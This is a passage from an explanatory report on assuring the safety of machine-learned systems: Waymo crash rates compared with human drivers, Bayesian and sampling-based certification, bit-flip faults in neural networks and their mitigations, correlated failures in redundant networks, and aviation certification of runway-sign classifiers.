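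Waymo's employees did this analysis. The latest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The June 2026 figures use the same methods on newer data, which Waymo publishes so that others can repeat the calculation.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, published its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in a July 2026 preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Driverless operators must report tiny scrapes that a human driver would ignore, so the three researchers read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. When no two of them agreed, they settled the case by discussion. They classed only 22% of the crashes as reportable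 or possibly reportable.

That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is 68%, with an interval of about 60% to 76% that accounts only for chance. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

The judgements are subjective and rely on the operators' own descriptions. Jang gave the same kind of descriptions to a language model and found that they often omit relevant facts. Among crashes where the operator had named a police agency elsewhere in its report, the model labelled 46% as not reportable because the description didn't mention the police. If Teoh and colleagues missed as many reportable crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 per million, still 37% below the human rate.

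The results by city are less consistent. IIHS reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin. The Austin figure is almost meaningless because Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, in which human drivers would have had about two crashes. The San Francisco figure is harder to dismiss, but Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. That explanation is unconfirmed but plausible, since Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there.

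None of these results carries over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early San Francisco data and found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human Uber drivers, while its competitor Cruise crashed significantly more often. Cruise's driverless programme closed after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Most operators publish too little mileage data for anyone to calculate a crash rate.

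### What the miles say about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. This is very weak evidence of safety, because at the human rate we would expect only about 0.55 deaths over that distance, with a 58% chance of none.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven almost the 275 million miles in the RAND report, and at about four million miles a week it must have passed that distance in early July. But the calculation requires those miles to be free of deaths, and they were not. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. A fair count has to include this death, even though nobody blames the Waymo, because the statistics for human drivers also include those whose cars were stopped. With one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, and with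 two it rises to 578 million.

Waymo does not publish deaths separately and says that it has not driven far enough for a significant result. As a rough check, if one to three of the crashes in the last row of the table above were fatal, the rate of fatal crashes could be as high as 1.7 to 2.9 per 100 million miles, well above the human figure, but it could also be far below that figure.

The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because the same kinds of crash cause both. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans had caused those crashes, so the simulations could not include fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

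### Disputes over the comparison

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that dividing crashes by miles does not make a comparison valid, because the result still depends on the benchmark, the location and the driving conditions. Critics have challenged all three.

Some critics say the average human driver is a poor standard because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on present traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. Waymo has some data on old cars from a study of insurance claims across 25 million miles, which it carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Its rate of injury claims was 92% lower than the rate for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than the rate for recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*,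 the engineer Philip Koopman objects to benchmarks that count only paid insurance claims. He also argues that an average can hide negligent behaviour and a shift of risk from one group of people to another.

Empty cars are another problem because there are fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes were empty, and that this explained about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. In that sample, 28% of all driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 44% of those with someone in the car. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion, there would be about 285 instead of 183, still 72% below the human figure. Waymo's best counterargument is that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

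Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison allows for this by using human crashes from the same areas, but it cannot adjust for the time of day, because human mileage is available only as an annual average. The human benchmark also changes between editions. In Waymo's March 2026 edition, the human injury crash rate for San Francisco was 7.25 per million miles, 8% higher than in the edition three months later. A shift of this size hardly matters when the reduction is 90%, but it would matter to anyone looking for small changes between editions. No statistical adjustment can extend the results to driving in snow, which these cities rarely get.

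Software changes raise a more fundamental difficulty, because the failure-free testing formula and similar methods assume that the system stays the same. Waymo pools the miles of all its versions. It argues that researchers did the same for automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. Between the two editions, from March to June 2026, the cumulative total of injury crashes rose by about 27 over 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million. The earlier average was 0.71, but the interval around the new figure runs from 0.35 to 0.78, so it is unclear whether the cars improved. A month of driving would probably be enough to detect an update that doubled the injury rate, but not one that raised it by a quarter.

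### Starting from a weak belief

Engineers test a new version in simulation and on closed roads before it drives on public roads. The RAND calculation leaves out this evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation could include it, but the engineers would have to state a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate. They can rarely justify so much detail, and their choice of prior can determine the result.

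Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed a more cautious method for driverless cars, called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers commit to one modest statement, such as "we are 50% confident that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human one". They then report the lowest confidence after the test that any prior distribution consistent with this statement would give.

Let p be the human rate, ε the better rate that the engineers hope for, and θ their initial confidence in it. After n miles without a death, the likelihood of a rate x is about e^(−nx), which falls as x rises. The least favourable prior therefore puts all of θ at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, where a car that is slightly too dangerous has the best chance of surviving the test. The confidence that the rate is no worse than p is then at least

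θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)).

With p at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a tenth of that, 95% confidence requires these distances:

| Initial confidence in the better rate | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Prior evidence shortens the test only when it is strong. The test in the second row starts with some evidence in the car's favour, but it is still longer than RAND's 275 million miles because the method accounts for the possibility that the car is only just worse than a human, which is the hardest case to rule out.

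If a death occurs, the least favourable prior moves θ to the lowest possible rate, because a nearly perfect car would almost never kill anyone. The engineers have to state that rate. If they choose one death in 10 billion miles, a single death during the 300 million miles of the second row reduces the confidence from 95% to 19%. This is very pessimistic, but it protects against engineers who choose a convenient prior after seeing the data.

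After an update, engineers can base part of θ for the new version on their confidence in the old one. To do so, they need an argument from outside the mathematics that the update did not make the car worse.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate a network's reliability before it is used on the road. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same right answer. For each cell, they estimate how often the car will encounter inputs in it (the cell's share of the operational profile) and what fraction of those inputs the network gets wrong (a measure of local robustness). They multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results to get the chance of a wrong answer on a random input.

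An invented example with four very large cells shows how the sum behaves:

| Conditions | Share of inputs | Fraction wrong | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8 in a million |
| Clear night | 17% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 in a million |
| Low sun | 2.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 2.9 in a million |
| Snow | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10 in a million |

The network gets about 15 inputs in a million wrong, and snow causes two thirds of these mistakes even though only one input in a thousand involves snow. If the company moves to a city where 5% of inputs involve snow, the total rises to about 500 in a million, although the network has not changed. Engineers can use such a table to decide where to test next and to estimate the failure rate in a new city, which they can't do from a crash rate.

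For images, both numbers for each cell are hard to estimate. Ten brightness levels for each of only 200 pixels give 10²⁰⁰ cells, so nearly every cell contains no recorded picture and its share has to be guessed. Researchers can use another network to compress each picture into a few numbers and divide the range of those numbers into cells. But the result depends on whether the compression keeps the details that matter, much as the proof for TaxiNet depended on its picture generator. Local robustness is also hard to estimate, because random changes to a picture's pixels do not produce changes in the scene, such as a child stepping out from behind a van. Estimates of the operational profile are worst for rare situations, which may well contribute most of the risk.

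Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't use the cells, but it is also hard to apply to images because it needs independent trials. Engineers would have to count each whole journey, rather than each image, as a trial, just as they would count whole approaches for the landing system.

### A proposal for certification by sampling

In April 2026, Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, proposed using such statistics to regulate AI in general. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act require acceptable risk without giving a number. In their first stage, a public authority sets a maximum failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate. In the second, the developer tests the network by sampling, without needing access to its weights:

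- Take a picture that the network classifies correctly, and make many slightly altered copies.
- Record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy.
- Check that these values follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary.
- Use the fitted distribution to calculate how often the wrong answer would win.
- Repeat this for many pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

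The network passes if the total is at most δ. Levy and Perl give the example of an automatic braking system that must detect pedestrians, where δ is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The first stage is the stronger part of the proposal. How many deaths to accept is a political question, and if an authority has to answer it publicly before the test, a developer cannot choose the limit afterwards. A regulator could also repeat the test after each software update.

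The second stage cannot certify a failure probability as low as the braking example requires. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which also produced the generalisation bound for the landing system. With 99% confidence, the margin for n pictures is √(4.6/2n). A million pictures give a margin of 0.0015, so the certified failure probability could not be below 0.15% even if the network made no mistakes. Reducing the margin to 10⁻⁹ takes 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the sample size in advance and that the inequality is conservative, but they do not give this figure.

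The normal distribution causes another problem, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean and a test on a few thousand copies can check the distribution's shape only much closer to the mean. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the fitted one, the failure probability is 25 times higher. Levy and Perl support the method by citing an experiment on the ACAS Xu networks in which the method's estimates were within 1% of exact results. That accuracy is impressive for common failures, but it does not show whether the method can measure a probability of one in a billion.

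The procedure also starts only from pictures that the network gets right, so a network that misses one pedestrian in a hundred in ordinary pictures could still get an excellent score. The score is a probability per picture, while δ is per hour, and an hour contains 108,000 pictures at 30 pictures a second.

Levy and Perl report no pictures, measured failure rate or certificate for the braking example, although they write that it "produces a concrete, auditable certificate". They call it a proof of concept and leave full validation to future work. They concede that sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures and that the certificate does not cover unfamiliar inputs. The method could be useful for comparing versions of a network, or for certifying failure rates of around 1%.

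### A fault in every car

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of the bus while its red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. NHTSA opened an investigation. Austin's school district counted about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses in the first months of the school year, including several after the company said it had updated the software. In December, Waymo filed a recall of the software in about 3,000 vehicles.

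Nobody was hurt in these cases, so none of them count in the table of injury crashes. Waymo's record for pedestrians was excellent both before and after the recall. Crash rates measure harm that has already happened, and a car can pass many stopped buses before a child steps out in front of one.

A fleet also fails differently from the same number of human drivers. People pass stopped school buses for individual reasons, such as impatience or distraction, and most drivers never do it. Cars that run the same software share its design faults, and each car will probably repeat an error whenever it meets the same situation. Suppose that an update makes a car pass one stopped bus in 100, and that each of 3,000 cars meets one bus per school day. The fleet would pass about 30 buses on the first day, and no one could have predicted this from the miles it drove before the update. Bad weather can also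 make many cars fail at once. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta when its cars could not handle flooding.

Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can repair every car within days, while no campaign has ever made all human drivers stop for school buses. But more cases occurred in Austin after the first update, so engineers also need evidence that a repair works.

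### One branch of a safety case

Waymo says that it uses a safety case, completed before release, to decide whether a new version is ready, and that it uses the crash record only after release, to check whether the process worked.

Several documents explain how to build a safety case. AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021, covers the machine-learned parts. Its six stages cover the network's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the installation in the vehicle. For each stage, it provides a template for the argument and lists the evidence to attach. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. It sets no failure rate, but it requires an independent assessment and contains long lists of hazards. The developer must address each hazard or explain why it does not apply. The standard also calls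 for indicators that show during operation when a claim in the safety case is false. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adapts the car industry's existing safety standards to parts that use AI.

One branch of an argument about school buses might look like this, with invented numbers:

- Claim: in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters, the network reports an extended stop arm early enough for the car to stop.
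- Conditions: city streets with speeds of up to 40 miles per hour, by day or night, with the bus in view.
- Requirement: a car at this speed that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 62 metres to stop, so the network must report the arm from at least 65 metres away.
- Data: the pictures show every local design of bus, from the front and the rear, in rain and darkness, with some arms partly hidden. The evidence is a count for each combination and an independent check of the labels.
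- Test: the network misses none of the arms in 3,000 separate encounters that the developers never used in training. By the failure-free testing formula, this supports the claim with 95% confidence.
- Operation: the network gives the same answers on the car's computer as in the laboratory, and engineers review the claim whenever a car passes a stopped bus.

Writing the argument out makes it easier to criticize. A reviewer can ask whether the 3,000 encounters involved 3,000 different buses or one bus in a single afternoon. A reviewer can also point out that the claim covers only seeing the stop arm. The car in Atlanta had already stopped before it drove on, so this branch could have been true and the failure would still have occurred. The safety case needs a second branch for the software that decides when to move off again.

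To check the claim, an outsider would need both the number of illegal passes and the number of stopped buses the cars had met. About 20 illegal passes would be consistent with one failure in 1,000 encounters if the cars in Austin had met some 20,000 stopped buses, but not if they had met 2,000. Waymo's safety page gives the miles its cars have driven in each city but not the number of stopped buses they have met.

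## Bit flips, redundant computers and networks that fail together

The school bus failures came from a design fault that every Waymo car shared. Physical faults usually affect one computer at a time, and they can make even a perfectly trained network give wrong answers. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge or as the state of a few transistors, and a passing particle can flip the bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call this a soft error because the chip still works afterwards. At ground level, neutrons cause many of these errors. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists voltage noise and ageing hardware as other causes.

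Some bit flips crash the program, which the operator will notice. Others cause silent data corruption, in which the computer keeps running, reports no error and delivers a wrong result. This corruption is especially hard to spot in a neural network, because almost any set of weights produces an answer that looks normal.

### What a flip does to one weight

Most networks store their weights as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base 2. A 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The weight 0.5 is 2⁻¹. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so the exponent bits hold 126, or 01111110 in binary. If a particle flips the first of these bits, they become 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2²⁵⁴⁻¹²⁷ = 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the particle flips the last bit of the fraction instead, the weight changes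 by only about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Flipping the second exponent bit from 1 to 0 turns the weight into 2⁻⁶⁵. This is so close to zero that the effect is practically the same as deleting one connection. But the first exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, so flipping it in a typical network nearly always makes the weight enormous.

Other formats limit the damage to different degrees. An 8-bit integer format stores a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a fixed step, here 1/128:

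| Format | 0.5 after a flip in the top exponent bit (top bit for the integer) | 0.5 after a flip in the lowest bit |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.50000006 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, 8 for the exponent) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.504 |
| float16 (16 bits, 5 for the exponent) | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
| 8-bit integer | −0.5 | 0.508 |

Even an enormous weight can be harmless if its input is zero, because the product is zero, or if it makes the sum hugely negative, because the function max(0, x) then replaces the sum with zero. Otherwise, the wrong value dominates the sum. Later layers may increase it beyond the largest number the format can hold, and the computer then records infinity or "not a number", which can spread through the rest of the calculation.

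### How often a flip changes the answer

Researchers measure the effect of bit flips by fault injection, in which they flip a bit on purpose and compare the network's answer with the one from a normal run. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017), Li, Hari and colleagues tested four image classifiers in six number formats on a simulated accelerator, a chip designed for neural network arithmetic. They flipped one bit per run and did 3,000 runs for each latch (a circuit that holds a bit during a calculation).

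*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), compares studies in which, on average, only about 0.1% to 1.6% of injected faults changed an image network's output. These results partly support the earlier belief, which the retrospective recalls, that networks are largely immune to soft errors because they tolerate small disturbances. However, the rates differ greatly between number formats, bits and layers.

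The number format made the largest difference. A flip changed AlexNet's top answer in 7.19% of runs with a 32-bit format that can hold values up to about two million, but in only about 0.03% with another 32-bit format that can hold values only up to 32. A flip can push a value much further from the correct one in the wider format. However, AlexNet's first layer normally produces values of up to almost 700, so the narrower format would also cut off some correct values.

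The number of layers matters because later steps can remove an error. In AlexNet, max(0, x) and pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, kept 84% of faults from reaching the last layer. ConvNet, the smallest network, has only five layers and ten possible answers. About 70% of bit flips in the accelerator's main buffer changed ConvNet's top answer, compared with less than 0.2% for the three larger networks.

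The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, suggests a limit of ten soft-error failures per billion hours for the whole chip. Li and colleagues estimated that each megabit of memory suffers about 20.5 bit flips per billion hours. The main buffer holds 6.1 megabits, and with ConvNet 69.7% of its flips cause failures, so this buffer alone causes about 87 failures per billion hours (20.5 × 6.1 × 0.697). Adding the other buffers brings the total to about 157 for ConvNet, but only about 3 to 4 for each of the larger networks.

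In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three open language models that are small by current standards, with about 4 to 9 billion weights each. Across 13 tasks, a single random bit flip lowered average accuracy by up to about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 on mathematics and programming.

Most of the harm from random bit flips may come from a single bit position. Microsoft's Phi model answered 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly without faults, but only 63% with a flip in the top exponent bit. With a flip in any other position, it answered at least 80% correctly. Each number had 16 bits, so if flips were equally likely in every position, the 21-point loss from the top exponent bit would alone lower average accuracy by about 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues measured the same average loss for random flips at the same stage.

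Flips in the last three or four blocks of layers did more harm than flips in earlier blocks, because fewer steps remained to dampen them. In long answers, a flipped weight did more harm than a flip in one calculation, because the model reuses the wrong weight for each new word.

Huang and colleagues rank the formats from most to least tolerant as integers, float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. Bfloat16 has the same exponent range as 32-bit floating point, but a random flip is twice as likely to hit its top exponent bit because it has half as many bits. The ranking is per flip, but a 32-bit copy of a network takes up twice as much memory for radiation to hit, so dangerous flips in stored weights should be equally common in these two formats.

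### Chips in a particle beam

Fault injection results depend on which faults researchers choose to inject. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) explains that particle-beam tests are closer to real conditions but reveal little about how an error spreads inside the chip.

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods. They exposed tensor processing units (TPUs), a type of accelerator, to as much radiation as the chips would receive in 104 million years on Earth. The faults corrupted rectangular blocks of outputs, not single bits. This casts some doubt on studies that flip one bit at a time, because later layers are probably less able to dampen a whole block of wrong values. The researchers then adjusted a fault injector to match the beam results, and it predicted failure rates to within a factor of 1.7 on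 average.

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of silent corruption. A commercial computer board in a proton beam repeatedly classified ten images in random order. In one batch of 100, the first 61 answers were right and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the images showed a bird. The answers arrived at the usual speed, the program kept running, and the system log and power readings looked normal. A memory test also found nothing, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory. The wrong answers stopped when the experiment reloaded the chip, as it did after every batch, so nobody knows how long they would have continued.

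The program also stopped working seven times during the tests. A monitor that checks whether the program is running would have caught those stops but not the 39 birds. Memon and colleagues therefore recommend checking the content of the answers. One simple way to do this is to insert an image with a known answer every second or so. This limits how long a lasting fault can go unnoticed, but it would miss a fault that affects only one image.

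All the failures occurred when the beam was wide enough to cover the board's main memory chip, which had no error correction. Memon and colleagues do not conclude that memory was the cause, because the order of the runs and the radiation dose also differed.

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Google's study of computing in orbit, gives failure rates for a much more powerful chip, a TPU tested in a proton beam. The TPU silently corrupted a result about once per 14 to 20 rad (a unit of radiation dose), had an uncorrectable memory error once per 44 rad, and crashed once per 5,000 rad.

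9to5Google quotes a more reassuring figure from the company, that memory irregularities began only at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the dose for a shielded five-year mission. That ratio implies a mission dose of roughly 700 rad. The 2,000 rad figure seems to refer to lasting damage rather than passing errors. If errors are as frequent per rad in orbit as in the beam, each chip would silently corrupt 35 to 50 results in five years, but only about one chip in seven would crash.

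Results from different beams and chips are hard to compare. NASA (2024) tested a low-power accelerator, the EdgeCortix SAKURA-I, with 200-MeV protons, partly to start developing a baseline test for such chips.

### Protecting memory and arithmetic

Spacecraft designers can buy radiation-tolerant chips, but *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) notes that these cost more and may be slower than commercial ones. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a test on a chip that keeps its circuit configuration in radiation-resistant flash memory, though radiation can still flip bits in the network's stored values.

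Error-correcting memory repairs such flips by storing extra check bits. For example, three check bits can protect four data bits, a, b, c and d. The first records whether a, b and d contain an odd or an even number of 1s. The second does the same for a, c and d, and the third for b, c and d. If a flips, the first two checks fail. No other single flip produces that pattern, so the memory can flip a back. But if a and b both flip, the second and third checks fail, and the memory wrongly changes c. Practical designs commonly add 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which takes 12.5% more storage, to correct any single flip and detect any two. This protects stored values but not arithmetic, and Li and colleagues warn that it can add very high overhead for the small buffers inside an accelerator.

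Range restriction limits the damage from arithmetic errors. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes a version called Ranger. It records the largest values in each layer while the network runs on a sample of its training data, then caps later values at those limits. In one example, a layer's values never exceed 10, and a fault turns a 2 into 1,026. Ranger reduces this to 10, which is still wrong but much less likely to change the network's answer. In a steering network, one fault changed the angle from 157 to −46 degrees, and Ranger brought it back to within half a degree of the original.

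Across six image classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of faults that changed the answer from 14.9% to 0.4%. The 14.9% is far higher than the 0.1% to 1.6% in the retrospective, so such percentages can be compared only when the faults and formats match. Ranger was less effective on one of two steering networks, where the share of harmful faults fell only from 20.4% to 7.4%. Chen and colleagues assumed that error correction already protected the memory, used only ten inputs per network, and left out the last layer, where a wrong value affects the answer directly.

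Ranger's low overhead matters because a car has little time to process each image. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 33 milliseconds per image and a network that takes 25.5 milliseconds. Protection must therefore add less than 30% to the network's running time, while running the network twice on the same processor would add 100%.

Engineers can instead duplicate or check only the most sensitive parts. Li and colleagues added protective circuitry to the latches that hold high-order bits. Huang and colleagues had a language model produce the first word of its answer twice and start again if the two words differed. They also used checksums on selected layers. Suppose a layer with weights 5 and 6 processes the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 4). The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Adding the inputs first gives (4, 6), and 5 × 4 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If a flip changes 39 to 55, the totals no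 longer match. But if a stored weight was already wrong, both calculations use it and still agree, so the memory that holds the weights needs its own protection.

| Protection | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Range restriction | Harmful faults fall from 14.9% to 0.4% in six classifiers | about 0.5% more arithmetic |
| Hardening the most sensitive latches | 100 times fewer latch failures | 20% to 25% more latch area |
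| Tripling a latch | a million times fewer failures of that latch | 250% more area for that latch |
| Checksums on selected layers | 80% to 90% of the lost accuracy recovered | about 31% of the cost of checking every layer |
| Producing the first word twice | 82% of harmful faults detected | 3.4% longer wait for the first word |

A protection can also do more harm than good. Huang and colleagues switched one sensitive type of layer in Phi to 8-bit integers. On the yes-or-no questions, accuracy with a fault rose from 79.35% to 81.74%, but accuracy without one fell from 84.00% to 82.93%. The change therefore raises overall accuracy only if faults affect more than about 31% of answers, and real soft errors are far rarer than that.

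### Two or three computers

The traditional protection is to run the same program on several computers and compare their outputs. With two, a difference reveals a fault but not which computer is wrong, so the system has to stop, try again or switch to a backup. With three, a voter can take the majority answer and the system can continue. If each computer independently has a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour of giving a wrong output, the probability that two of the three do so in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

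Comparing the outputs of redundant computers would have exposed the 39 birds at the first wrong answer. The F-15's learning network ran on a single research computer, so this check was not available. Redundancy doubles or triples the hardware, power use and heat, and it needs a voter that must itself be reliable. Engineers also need to choose carefully what to compare, because most flips never affect the answer and comparing every intermediate value would cause many needless alarms. Different chips may also round differently, and the comparison then has to allow for small differences.

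None of this helps with a learned mistake. If a shadow caused one copy of TaxiNet to make an error, two other identical copies would make the same error, and the voter would detect no disagreement.

### Different networks, same mistakes

The obvious remedy is to use different networks, and *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests varying their design, training data or random starting weights. This applies N-version programming, the redundant software that Butler and Finelli examined, to machine learning. The paper says that ensembles improve reliability by combining models whose errors are independent, but engineers would have to demonstrate that independence.

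Suppose two networks each err once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both err together once in a million cases. If a tenth of each network's errors coincide with the other's, both err together once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. With a third network that has the same overlap with each of the others, a majority vote fails in one to three cases per 10,000, only about 3 to 10 times less often than a single network.

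An overlap of this size can arise even if the networks share nothing but their input pictures. Suppose that 1% of pictures contain glare, and that each network misreads 9% of those but only 0.01% of the rest. Each network then errs about once in 1,000 pictures. Even if the two err independently within each group, both misread 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81%, of the pictures with glare. That is about one picture in 12,000 overall, roughly 80 times the one in a million expected from multiplying their overall error rates.

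The best-known evidence against independent failures is still the experiment in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the versions did not fail independently. In a follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson report that the individual versions were extremely reliable, so high quality did not prevent shared failures.

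*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using different agents, models and programming languages. On average, a single program failed on 387 of a million test inputs, and a majority vote among three programs failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input on average. The paper traces many of the joint failures to places where the specification was hard or ambiguous. It concludes that the method is useful. That is fair for everyday software, since voting cut failures by two thirds and 11,844 of the three-program combinations did not fail at all.

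The same result is discouraging for critical systems, because safety calculations depend on the number of failures that remain after a vote, and that number is nearly 300 times what independence would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring the fraction of the gain expected under independence that a vote actually delivers. This measure gives a respectable-sounding 66% for the same failure counts, despite the large excess of remaining failures.

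Training data takes the place of the specification for neural networks, so a gap in the data or a consistent labelling mistake can affect every design trained on it. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) summarises recent studies of voting among language models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that voting sometimes did no better than a single answer and could amplify shared misconceptions. Turkmen and colleagues found that correlated errors limited the gain from majority voting. These studies support the general concern about shared errors, but they do not show how many errors two runway detectors would share.

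Networks can also fail together because they receive the same bad input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about language models that all consult the same corrupted source. Two different vision networks that share a camera, such as TaxiNet and its camera-based monitor, have the same problem.

Different networks are still useful for detecting errors. If they share a tenth of their errors, comparing their outputs reveals the other nine tenths. The networks in the example would disagree on 18 pictures in 10,000, or about once every 19 seconds at 30 pictures a second, so the system also needs a safe way to handle frequent disagreements.

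Engineers can measure the overlap directly if they have enough labelled pictures. In 100,000 representative pictures, the first network should make about 100 errors, and the second should share about 10 of them if the overlap is a tenth. Showing that there is almost no overlap is much harder. By the 3/p formula, supporting a claim that the joint error rate is at most one in a million takes three million independent pictures without a joint error. Labelling them at Daedalean's 20 seconds per picture would take nearly 17,000 hours. Critical systems require far lower rates, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at those rates.

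## Certifying a network under old and new aviation rules

A pair of different networks, with a program that compares their outputs, is also the basis of a proposal to certify a neural network under the aviation software rules that already exist. Konstantin Dmitriev and Florian Holzapfel of the Technical University of Munich developed it with Johann Schumann of NASA Ames. Their system reads the signs beside runways and taxiways in pictures from a forward-facing camera. They considered three uses, each with its own assurance level:

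- Displaying the signs to pilots, who still look out of the window, needs level D because a failure would have minor effects.
- Warning the crew, or braking automatically, when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without clearance needs level C.
- Guiding an aircraft that taxis by itself needs level B or A, depending on the type of aircraft.

### What level D does not ask

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, argue that a fixed network can meet every level D objective in DO-178C. In their scheme, engineers train the network during system design, then give it to the software team as a finished design. The network's arithmetic serves as the low-level requirements, which programmers implement in code. A supplement to DO-178C already allows something similar for control systems that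 engineers design as mathematical models.

This does not make the weights easier to trace to the written requirements, but DO-178C requires developers to trace and test low-level requirements only at level C and above. At level D, they test the high-level requirements, which people write in words. Three of the objectives on checking the design, the code and the test coverage apply at level D, and the only one that matters here is that the tests cover every high-level requirement.

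Dmitriev and colleagues also considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C permits. They rejected the idea because developers would have to verify all the behaviour the file produces, which is impossible for a large network.

The argument seems right, but it is about what the rules require and adds no evidence about the network. This lack of evidence is tolerable at level D, where about 3,000 hours of testing can check the permitted failure rate directly.

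### Two networks for level C

At level C the missing low-level requirements do matter. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, therefore added a second network that differs from the first in as many ways as they could arrange:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them |
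| Main image-processing part | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of training pictures | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements also call for different hardware and different testers. A monitor forwards the first network's output only if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. It compares the places by dividing the area where the two networks' boxes overlap by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they overlap by 800 square pixels and cover 2,400, which gives a score of 0.33. The monitor would accept this pair because its threshold is 0.32.

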